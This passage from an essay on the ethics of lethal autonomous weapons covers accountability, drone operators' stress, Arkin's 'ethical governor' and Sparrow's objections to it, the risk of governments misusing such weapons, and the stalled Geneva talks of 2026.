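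The law is clearer about states. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, finds that military AI raises no unique issues for state responsibility. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, whatever weapons they use, and no guilty mind is required. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states liable for harm done by autonomous weapons even when no individual has committed a crime. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) blames any accountability gap on deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, rather than on the technology. Krishnan made a similar point in 2010 about grossly negligent governments.

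Holding the state responsible could get compensation for the family on the tractor, but it might not get them the explanation that Sparrow thinks relatives deserve. As *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out, a state could hold all the evidence needed to establish its responsibility and disclose none of it to its own public.

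## What killing by machine does to soldiers and their enemies

People who say that autonomous weapons dehumanize war may mean that it is unfair to kill while risking nothing, that soldiers will stop caring about the people their machines kill, or that armies will treat the enemy as less than human. Krishnan made a version of each claim in 2010. The claims need separate answers because, for example, a soldier could kill without risk and still feel terrible guilt.

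### Killing without risk

Krishnan told Dabringer that any deadly attack by autonomous weapons "could look like a massacre", even if the target "somehow deserved it". Machines that can shoot further than any rifle might, for example, kill all two hundred soldiers in an advancing infantry unit. With no civilians nearby, the attack would respect the principles of distinction and proportionality, but Krishnan thinks we would still feel uncomfortable.

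But armies already fight like this with artillery and missiles. Gunners often cannot see the people they kill, and an officer who launches a cruise missile may be a thousand kilometres from its target. If one-sidedness makes an attack wrong, many ordinary bombardments are wrong too. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, accepts that risk-free war causes moral problems, such as making war more likely, but says that long-distance weapons in general cause them too.

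In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that commanders must not expose soldiers to lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve something good that safer means cannot, so it is wrong to send a person to defuse a bomb if a robot can do it. Strawser also rejected the fairness argument, denying that soldiers fighting for a just cause owe their enemies a fair fight. By the same reasoning, a police officer need not take off her body armour just because the gunman has none.

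This is a good reply to Krishnan on fairness, but it does little to justify autonomous weapons. Strawser was defending remotely piloted aircraft, whose crews are already out of danger, so letting the aircraft choose its own targets would not make those crews any safer. His principle favours autonomy only when the alternative is sending people into danger, for example because the enemy is jamming the radio link.

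Krishnan's word "massacre" fits best when the victims are helpless. Soldiers who are losing badly can normally surrender, but not to a machine that does not recognise that they are surrendering. Sparrow points out that a warship whose guns have been destroyed may look the same on radar as one that can still fight. The disabled ship's crew could at least hope that a human enemy would notice the difference.

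### Managers of violence

Krishnan called autonomous weapons "devices rather than tools", because soldiers place them on the battlefield and then leave them to work. He feared soldiers would become "managers of violence" who no longer felt guilty about the deaths. More people might then die, which he considered a moral problem even if all of them were lawful targets.

This argument assumes that most people find killing very hard, that their reluctance keeps the number of deaths down, and that a machine that chooses the victims removes that reluctance. Krishnan said that killing had always been difficult for the great majority of people and that "it would be better if it stayed that way". As an example, he cited the argument that nuclear-armed bombers should keep their human crews because people will pull the trigger only in extreme circumstances, whereas a robot just follows an algorithm.

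The example is not very reassuring, because the crews sent to drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki dropped them. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, recall Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who played a fairly minor part in the Hiroshima bombing. He later felt immense guilt and became a psychiatric patient, but reluctance prevents deaths only if people feel it beforehand and act on it. Still, a crew can refuse an insane order, and even a small chance of refusal is worth keeping when one bomb could destroy a city.

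### Is there a natural inhibition to kill?

The most famous evidence for such an inhibition comes from S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian who interviewed infantry companies after battles in the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he wrote that on average about 15 per cent of the men had fired at the enemy, rising to about a quarter in the best companies. He attributed this partly to an upbringing that forbids killing. Dave Grossman, a former army officer, built on Marshall's work in *On Killing* (1995) and argued that more realistic training had raised the firing rate to over 90 per cent by the Vietnam War.

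Historians have since cast serious doubt on Marshall's figures. Roger Spiller reported in 1988 that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign of the statistics, and that an assistant who had accompanied Marshall could not remember him asking who had fired. Robert Engen later studied wartime questionnaires completed by Canadian infantry officers and found little sign that their men failed to shoot. Even if Marshall's percentages were right, they would not prove that conscience was the reason, since a soldier may hold his fire because he can't see a target or doesn't want to give away his position.

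There is better evidence that people dislike performing violent acts. In an experiment published in 2012, Fiery Cushman and colleagues asked volunteers to simulate violent acts they knew were harmless, such as firing a disabled handgun at the experimenter. The volunteers showed a stronger physical stress response than people who watched such acts or made similar movements with no violent meaning. This laboratory result gives Krishnan some support, because the response depended on performing the act and launching an autonomous weapon feels nothing like shooting someone, but it doesn't show that soldiers in battle hold their fire.

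Grossman's figures also create a problem for Krishnan. If training raised the firing rate from 15 to 90 per cent, armies overcame most of the inhibition against killing decades ago, without robots. Many people are probably reluctant to kill, but it is much less certain that this reluctance restrains a modern army.

### Predator crews and jet pilots

Krishnan said that Predator operators "actually seem to suffer from higher levels of stress than jet pilots" on combat missions, but he named no study. In the introduction to the same volume, Dabringer and Canning mention recent Air Force reports that the psychological effects might be much smaller than generally assumed.

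One comparison available at the time was Thompson and Tvaryanas's *A Survey of Fatigue in Selected United States Air Force Shift Worker Populations* (2006). They gave five fatigue questionnaires to 172 people, including 31 Predator crew members and 54 crew members of AWACS radar planes. The Predator squadron scored worse on four of the five. But AWACS crews are not jet pilots on combat missions, and the questionnaires measured tiredness and emotional exhaustion, not trauma. Maintenance staff, who fired no missiles, were as tired as aircrew, which suggests that workload was the main cause.

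Later surveys also found fatigue and stress among drone crews. Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues (2008), in *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue*, questioned 66 Predator pilots and sensor operators after their squadron changed its shifts. Fatigue had not improved, and the researchers blamed a shortage of staff. Defense One's *Air Force UAV operators face long hours, erratic schedules* (2011) describes an Air Force survey in which 46 per cent of Predator and Reaper pilots had high operational stress, mostly because of long hours and frequent shift changes.

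Jean Otto and Bryant Webber tested Krishnan's claim more directly in 2013. They compared all 709 drone pilots with all 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who served in the US Air Force from 2003 to 2011, according to Psychiatric News' *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes no Matter What Type of Aircraft They Fly* (2013). The adjusted rates of post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety did not differ significantly. UAS Vision's *UAS Pilots Have Same Mental Health Rates as Jet Pilots* reports that drone pilots had 60 per cent more mental health problems before the researchers adjusted for age, deployments, time in service and earlier mental health problems. Otto had expected drone pilots to do worse. Kelly's *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots* quotes her explanation that they "witness the carnage", while other pilots leave as soon as they can.

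Air Force medical records up to June 2019 fit Krishnan's claim somewhat better. Drone pilots received mental or behavioural health diagnoses more often than pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed. After adjustment, the two groups' rates were 44 and 31 per cent, respectively, of the rate in other Air Force jobs. The figure for drone pilots may be slightly too high because it includes diagnoses that some of them received in earlier jobs. All pilots also have a reason to hide symptoms, since a diagnosis can stop them flying.

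Army drone operators show a similar pattern when compared with soldiers on the ground. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, cite a finding that 8.2 per cent of US Army drone operators developed post-traumatic stress disorder within two years, against a typical 10 to 18 per cent of deployed combat troops. They warn that the usual definition of the disorder may exclude operators who were never in danger. They also report that operators who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than those who only watch, though the two groups may not differ in formal diagnoses.

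Krishnan's claim was unproven when he made it, and the later evidence is mixed. Killing by remote control seems to trouble some operators, but those surveyed give much more weight to night shifts and understaffing.

### Should killing stay distressing?

If operators suffer, an army could spare them by letting a reliable machine choose the targets. Krishnan raised this possibility himself but objected that it would lead to emotional disengagement. He therefore treats the operators' distress as a reason to automate, but also wants killing to stay distressing. Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, whom Renic and Schwarz cite, see this disengagement as a benefit because autonomous weapons could protect soldiers from moral injury, the lasting distress of having acted against one's conscience.

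Krishnan could answer that the distress protects other people. An operator who dreads killing a child may wait another minute to see who comes out of a house. We already expect soldiers to accept some physical danger to avoid killing civilians, and might expect them to accept some mental suffering too. But distress protects nobody if it comes only after the attack and doesn't change how the operator behaves on the next mission. Krishnan didn't distinguish this kind of distress from the kind that makes operators more careful. The studies of drone crews did not measure whether distressed operators fire less often, and exhausted operators may make more mistakes.

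The studies also make Krishnan's dilemma less severe. If much of the stress comes from long hours and understaffing, an air force can reduce it by hiring more crews while leaving the decision to kill with a person. The crews would still feel guilt, but Krishnan did not want to remove that.

### When killing becomes routine

Renic and Schwarz reach a conclusion similar to Krishnan's without relying on firing rates. They use the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who tried to explain in 1973 how people come to take part in massacres. Kelman identified three processes that weaken moral restraint:

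- **Authorization:** people treat the decision to kill as one that a higher authority has already made.
- **Routinization:** the work becomes a series of small technical tasks, so people have few occasions to ask whether it is right.
- **Dehumanization:** people stop seeing the victims as human beings to whom moral rules apply.

Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons strengthen all three. Operators defer to a computer they do not fully understand, have only seconds to respond, and see targets that software has reduced to statistical patterns. This explains how soldiers could become managers of violence without becoming cruel.

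However, Renic and Schwarz's historical examples also show restraint failing when people do all the killing. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by the number of enemy dead, which encouraged soldiers to count almost anyone as an enemy. Renic and Schwarz accept that people often fail to show restraint, but reply that a person can at least recognise when to stop, while an autonomous weapon cannot. How much this difference matters depends on how often people do stop, which Renic and Schwarz do not estimate.

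The American drone programme is closer to what Krishnan feared, although its weapons were teleoperated. He warned in 2010 that robotic weapons made it too easy for armed forces and intelligence services to kill particular people, and that war might come to consist of assassinations. Ten years later, in an interview that Renic and Schwarz quote, Barack Obama said of the programme that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had needed to impose reforms.

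Renic and Schwarz add that mainly policymakers did the dehumanizing, and that many accounts of drone strikes emphasise intimacy and strain. Physical distance may therefore matter less than whether anyone has to watch the victim. A drone crew may follow a man for days and see much more of him than an artillery gunner would. If an autonomous weapon replaced that crew, hunting a particular man could become as impersonal as shelling a trench. Krishnan can therefore still say that autonomy would remove a restraint that drone crews have, even though artillery already kills at a distance.

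The change might also be hard to reverse. Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, discusses the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea of moral deskilling. On this view, soldiers learn good judgement by practising it, so an army that lets machines make hard decisions will eventually have few people who can. Nigel Biggar replies that soldiers will become "differently skilled", and Guha and Galliott call Vallor's prediction speculative. Güneysu answers that researchers have documented deskilling in other occupations, including nursing.

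Güneysu's main military example is Gaza, where Israeli officers used a system called Lavender to produce lists of people to kill. One source told the journalist Yuval Abraham that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was male. If this account is accurate, it shows how routine approval can become. But Lavender only recommended targets, and Güneysu also blames the Israeli army's long-standing rules of engagement for harm to civilians. Güneysu accepts that more research is needed to establish how much of the dehumanization was due to AI.

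### Respect for the enemy

Krishnan also worried about the people these weapons attack. In the worst case, he said, humans would figure in war only as "targets and victims and not as fighters and deciders". In the best case, robots would limit violence and fewer people would suffer. He did not explain what would be wrong with the worst case if no more people died than in an ordinary war.

Sparrow's explanation starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that we must treat even our enemies as persons. An attacker who respects the principle of distinction does this by considering whether his targets are combatants or have a right not to be attacked. If a machine makes the choice, nobody seems to have considered the victim. This would be disrespectful even if the machine never hit the wrong person.

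Sparrow then raises a serious objection to his own argument. Unless the machine is a genuine agent, it is only a tool, and the officer who launches it does the killing. That officer may not know who will die, but the same is true of an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates or a soldier who lays a mine. If they can respect their enemies, so can the officer who launches an autonomous weapon.

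Sparrow answers that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no pain, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and societies differ over what counts as mutilation. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, which he interprets as a belief that such killing treats people like vermin. He admits that an argument from convention is weaker than critics of autonomous weapons would like, but considers it strong enough to justify a treaty against such weapons.

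The survey only weakly supports this, since the respondents may have feared malfunctions rather than been offended by disrespect. Conventions also change, and Krishnan expected this one to. He told Dabringer that the public would eventually accept robotic warfare, and compared this with how quickly people had got used to mobile phones and the internet. If he was right, Sparrow's objection will weaken as the weapons spread. Sparrow could reply that this is a reason to ban them early, but a later generation that felt no revulsion would have less reason to keep the ban.

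Renic and Schwarz, who do not rely on public opinion in the same way, accept that a missile does the same damage whether a person or a machine fires it. They argue that the wrong lies in how the victim was selected. Software estimates the probability that someone belongs to a category, but it cannot weigh everything that might make it right or wrong to kill that person. Human soldiers also put people into categories, often by uniform alone. The objection is therefore strongest in counter-terrorism and city fighting, where appearance reveals little about who is a fighter, and weakest in a battle between uniformed armies.

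## Whether machines could fight more ethically than soldiers

Human soldiers also commit war crimes, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines might commit fewer. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he accepts that autonomous weapons would never behave perfectly but is convinced that they could behave better than soldiers do.

A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of its target, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. It doesn't feel anger or a desire for revenge. It may eventually have better sensors than any soldier, and it can combine information from many sources faster. Arkin also hopes that robots could avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress ignore whatever contradicts their expectations. He thinks this partly explains why the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in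 1988. Robots working alongside soldiers could also report the soldiers' crimes, which might deter them.

Some of these advantages do not require autonomy. The operator of a teleoperated weapon is also out of danger and so can wait, and an unarmed camera could record crimes. Arkin's case for letting the machine decide rests mainly on the machine's speed and its freedom from anger and stress.

### The survey of troops in Iraq

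Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 survey of 1,320 US soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. The military had assessed its troops' mental health there since 2003, but this was the first assessment to cover battlefield ethics, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*.

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
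| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 per cent of the troops surveyed admitted mistreating noncombatants, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants, which supports Arkin's view that a machine without anger might behave better.

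However, most of these figures describe attitudes. The 10 per cent who admitted mistreatment had needlessly damaged property or hit or kicked someone, so the survey provides no rate of unlawful killing to compare with a robot's. Better leadership might also reduce mistreatment, since over a quarter of soldiers and a third of marines did not agree that their superiors had made it clear that they should not mistreat noncombatants. Army researchers later gave an infantry brigade in Iraq ethics training based on film clips and discussions, and its soldiers reported less misconduct afterwards.

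The survey also comes from a counterinsurgency, but Arkin told Dabringer that he proposed ethical robots only for future wars and not for that kind of war. He also said that armed autonomous robots were unsuitable wherever many civilians were present. Soldiers fighting a tank battle in empty country have few chances to mistreat civilians, so robots could not improve much on their record.

### How the ethical governor works

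To make a robot obey the law, Arkin designed the ethical governor, a software component that checks each proposed lethal action against coded rules and blocks those that break them. He took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits. The robot's control software proposes an attack, and the governor then makes four checks before the weapons can fire:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility". The sensors also have to supply a degree of certainty about what the target is. If this is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire, but it can try to get a better look.
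2. It checks these statements against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the orders require force, for example because they say that the robot must attack enemy convoys. If they don't, it blocks the attack even though nothing forbids it.
4. It weighs military necessity against civilian harm. Starting with the most effective weapon, it looks for the release point that would do the least harm, and tries a weaker weapon if the harm is still too great. If no option is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

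We can write the whole test compactly. Let λ be the certainty about the target, τ the threshold, m the target's military necessity, and H(w, x) the expected civilian harm from releasing weapon w at point x. The governor permits an attack only if λ ≥ τ, no prohibition is true, at least one requirement to use force is true, and some permitted w and x give H(w, x) ≤ L(m). L(m) is the most harm allowed at that level of necessity, and the prototype used these values:

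| Military necessity (m) | Most civilian harm allowed, L(m) |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Arkin and his colleagues made up these values and the data on each weapon for the demonstration. "High" was the top category, so the limit would never block an attack on a target of the highest importance.

### The cemetery and the convoy

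In 2009 Arkin and two colleagues tested the governor in a computer simulation. An unmanned aircraft armed with missiles and 500-pound bombs patrolled an area with two zones where it was allowed to attack. The researchers set its control software to propose attacking any enemy it identified, so that only the governor could stop an attack.

In the first zone, the aircraft found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor recorded that the target was identified, inside the zone, and close to a cultural landmark. One prohibition barred attacks on any identified target near such a landmark, so the governor blocked the attack at the second check and reported the reason.

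The programmers had turned a legal rule against attacking cultural property into a simpler and stricter rule against attacking anything near it. The rule took no account of the funeral, so it would not have protected the soldiers if they had been burying their comrade in an open field. American forces faced a similar choice in Afghanistan in 2006, when a drone photographed a large group of suspected Taliban at a funeral, and they held their fire without a governor to stop them.

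In the second zone, the aircraft found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. No prohibition barred an attack on the convoy, and the orders required one. The governor selected a bomb because it had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, against 20 per cent for a missile. It rejected release points that would damage either building and found one that spared both, but the bomb might still kill the people in the taxi. The governor allowed this risk because the table permitted a low level of civilian harm.

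A human commander might lawfully make the same choice. But people, not the governor, judged whether destroying the convoy was worth a civilian's life. They did so in advance, by rating the target's importance and filling in the table.

Arkin and his colleagues also assumed that the aircraft could reliably tell combatants from noncombatants. The simulation therefore shows that the governor can apply its rules, but not that it would save civilians in a real war. If recognition software mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, the rule protecting ambulances will not stop the attack. The general-purpose AI systems in the Vals AI test made errors of this kind. The target-detection software on drones in Ukraine partly supports Arkin's prediction about sensors, but detecting a vehicle is easier than telling whether its crew is trying to surrender.

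In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin calls the work on these problems "baby-steps" and supports a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they meet international standards. He considers an outright ban premature because, if robots could eventually protect civilians better than soldiers do, there might be a moral duty to use them.

### Can rules replace a conscience?

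Krishnan told Dabringer in 2010 that what people were calling a robot conscience was "little more than a system of rules". The rules might work well or badly, but he thought they were no substitute for compassion and the ability to feel guilty.

Arkin was already studying whether an artificial form of guilt could reduce harm to civilians. According to Park's *Ronald C. Arkin*, Arkin's design also includes an "ethical adaptor", which reviews the robot's actions afterwards and updates its constraints. Guilt makes people more careful after doing something wrong, and the adaptor could reproduce that useful effect. But it helps only after the harm has happened, and only if the machine recognises that it did wrong, whereas compassion can stop a soldier before he fires.

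Arkin and Krishnan also disagree about soldiers' reluctance to shoot to kill. Park reports that Arkin's 2009 book treats it as a problem for military effectiveness, while Krishnan wants to preserve it. A robot would lack both the anger that makes some soldiers kill too readily and the reluctance that holds others back. Arkin's survey measured the harm associated with anger but not how many people are alive because a soldier hesitated.

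Krishnan also doubted that robots could tell a threatening person from a harmless one. He said it was hard enough for a computer to recognise a human shape, and much harder to recognise that the person was armed and dangerous. Software has since become much better at recognising people and weapons, but a weapon does not prove a threat. Sparrow points out that men in many war zones carry guns as a matter of honour, and that a decommissioned tank may be standing in a playground.

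Krishnan considered two ways around the problem, both from the engineer John Canning. One was to let robots attack only military equipment. Krishnan accepted this in principle, but it would be of little use against the insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, who travelled in civilian cars and trucks or on horses. The other was to give robots non-lethal weapons and have them call a human operator when they needed lethal force. Krishnan replied that such robots would still attack many innocent people, so the weapons would have to be very mild.

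### Sparrow's objections to Arkin

Sparrow thinks the governor treats ethics too simply, as a list of clear rules with a clear order of priority. Whether a killing is murder, for example, depends on intentions, rights and legitimacy, which a computer cannot yet judge. Arkin replies that a robot does not need all of a human's moral faculties to follow the laws of war in narrow situations. He is right about simple prohibitions, because a machine can follow a rule against bombing hospitals without understanding why murder is wrong.

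The reply works less well for proportionality. Sparrow points out that the number of civilian deaths an attack can justify depends on what the attack would achieve, whether there is another way to achieve it and whether the chance will come again. These can change during a mission. A convoy that was unimportant at take-off may turn towards a decisive battle, but the governor will keep using the old rating unless someone updates it. The law can also be unclear, and programmers would then have to choose an answer that lawyers have not agreed on. The lawyer Sarah Knuckey, whose comments accompany Park's synopsis, mentions a decade of heated debate over when civilians are taking a direct part in hostilities.

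Arkin suggests that a human operator could monitor the robot's reasoning and step in, and others want the robot to ask for help when it is unsure. Sparrow objects that this would bring back the delays and radio links that armies want to avoid by using autonomous robots. He adds that if we cannot trust a machine's ethical judgements, we cannot trust it to notice which ones are doubtful. This goes slightly too far, since even an unreliable system may recognise some of its hard cases, but it would not ask for help when it is confident and wrong.

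Sparrow also rejects Arkin's standard of comparison. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow argues that we can reasonably expect soldiers to obey the rules perfectly, even though they seldom do. He adds that only someone who cares solely about the number of deaths would deploy a machine they expect to break the rules.

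This is too strict. Commanders know that some of their soldiers will probably commit crimes, yet we accept that they may sometimes send soldiers to war. If a robot killed fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaced, that would be a strong reason to use it, but Arkin's simulation does not show that any robot would.

Sparrow thinks robots might distinguish targets more reliably than people in some settings, such as combat against submarines, aircraft or tanks within a defined area. Recognising surrender would still be difficult there. Most of these settings also have few civilians, so the robots would have fewer civilian lives to save.

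### Governments that remove the safeguards

By 2013 Krishnan accepted much of Arkin's argument and worried more about the governments that controlled the weapons. In his essay for E-IR, he wrote that a government facing defeat might remove the safeguards, and that a criminal government could use the weapons against its own people.

The ethical governor would not be hard to disable. Each rule has a setting that marks it as active or inactive, and the governor ignores inactive rules. Changing the permanent rules, which come from the laws of war, requires two-key permission. This might stop a rogue officer but not a government that controls both keys.

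Arkin lists genocidal thinking among the human motives for killing civilians and says such motives are "alien" to artificial intelligence. But a government that has such motives can use obedient machines to act on them. Krishnan wrote that robots would not hesitate to carry out a genocide, "while human soldiers normally would". He believed that only a very small number of psychopaths and sociopaths could be turned into highly effective killers, and that robots would make genocide faster and much larger.

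History does not support such confidence in human soldiers. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. One of the soldiers, Dražen Erdemović, testified that he at first refused to shoot, but that his superiors told him to hand over his rifle and join the victims. He then killed about 70 people by his own estimate. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a German police battalion whose commander offered to excuse men from shooting the Jews of a Polish village in 1942. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at once. Most of the battalion were ordinary middle-aged conscripts. Genocide can also be fast without advanced weapons. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes and guns murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days.

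But these cases also show why a government might want machines. Some of Browning's policemen found ways to stop shooting after they had started, and the strain on the killers was one reason the Nazis turned to gas. Erdemović later refused to take part in another massacre, though others carried it out, and his confession helped establish what had happened. A government with autonomous weapons would need fewer willing killers and leave fewer witnesses. An ethical governor that nobody could switch off might block orders that these men obeyed, but a government planning genocide would have no reason to install one.

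Krishnan's warning about repression is more convincing. He imagined police drones that would constantly watch citizens and might incapacitate or kill people on watch lists. Rulers who use violence against their own people normally need the cooperation of soldiers, who sometimes refuse. In Manila in February 1986, crowds blocked the marines whom President Ferdinand Marcos had sent against a rebellion, and the marines did not open fire. Marcos fled the country within days, but he might have stayed in power if he had had enough obedient machines.

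### Krishnan's limits and the Geneva talks

In 2010 Krishnan considered restricting autonomous weapons to defensive roles the most important limit on their use. He also opposed using them among civilians, even when armed only with non-lethal weapons, and wanted to limit their firepower and keep them away from authoritarian governments, terrorists and private military companies. In 2013 he called for international limits on their use outside war zones, including by police. Such limits address his worry about governments better than the ethical governor does, if other states can check whether a government is complying.

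Krishnan saw that a ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. If a treaty still allowed teleoperated weapons, a software upgrade could secretly make them autonomous. Inspectors would therefore have to read the source code, which no country was likely to show them. Krishnan recalled that the 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspections and that the Soviet Union violated it on a massive scale. He therefore proposed capping the number of all military robots above a certain size, autonomous or not, because inspectors can count aircraft without knowing what software they run.

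The cap made more sense when the important armed drones were large aircraft, of which the United States had almost 200 in 2010. Ukraine alone now makes millions of drones, most of them small and cheap. A cap on large machines would not cover these, and inspectors could not realistically count them all. Krishnan's other limits would be easier to write into a treaty, but both sides in Ukraine already use AI-guided attack drones, so states would be giving up weapons they rely on.

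The states that met in Geneva in November 2026 did not adopt any of these limits. Before the meeting, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that both countries looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules. The United States wanted five more years of work on a non-binding text, and the leading military powers argued that existing law was enough, according to Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026).

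Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened, although a clear majority had backed it. The conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three on the last night. The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that experts will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding.

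Krishnan predicted in 2010 that states able to build autonomous weapons would not give them up entirely, but he hoped they would accept limits. Løvold concludes that states serious about limits must now pursue them elsewhere. A group of willing states could write a treaty without Russia or the United States, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the treaty would not bind countries that stayed out. The Geneva convention also applies only to armed conflict, so even a strict new protocol under it would not stop police from using the drones that Krishnan feared.
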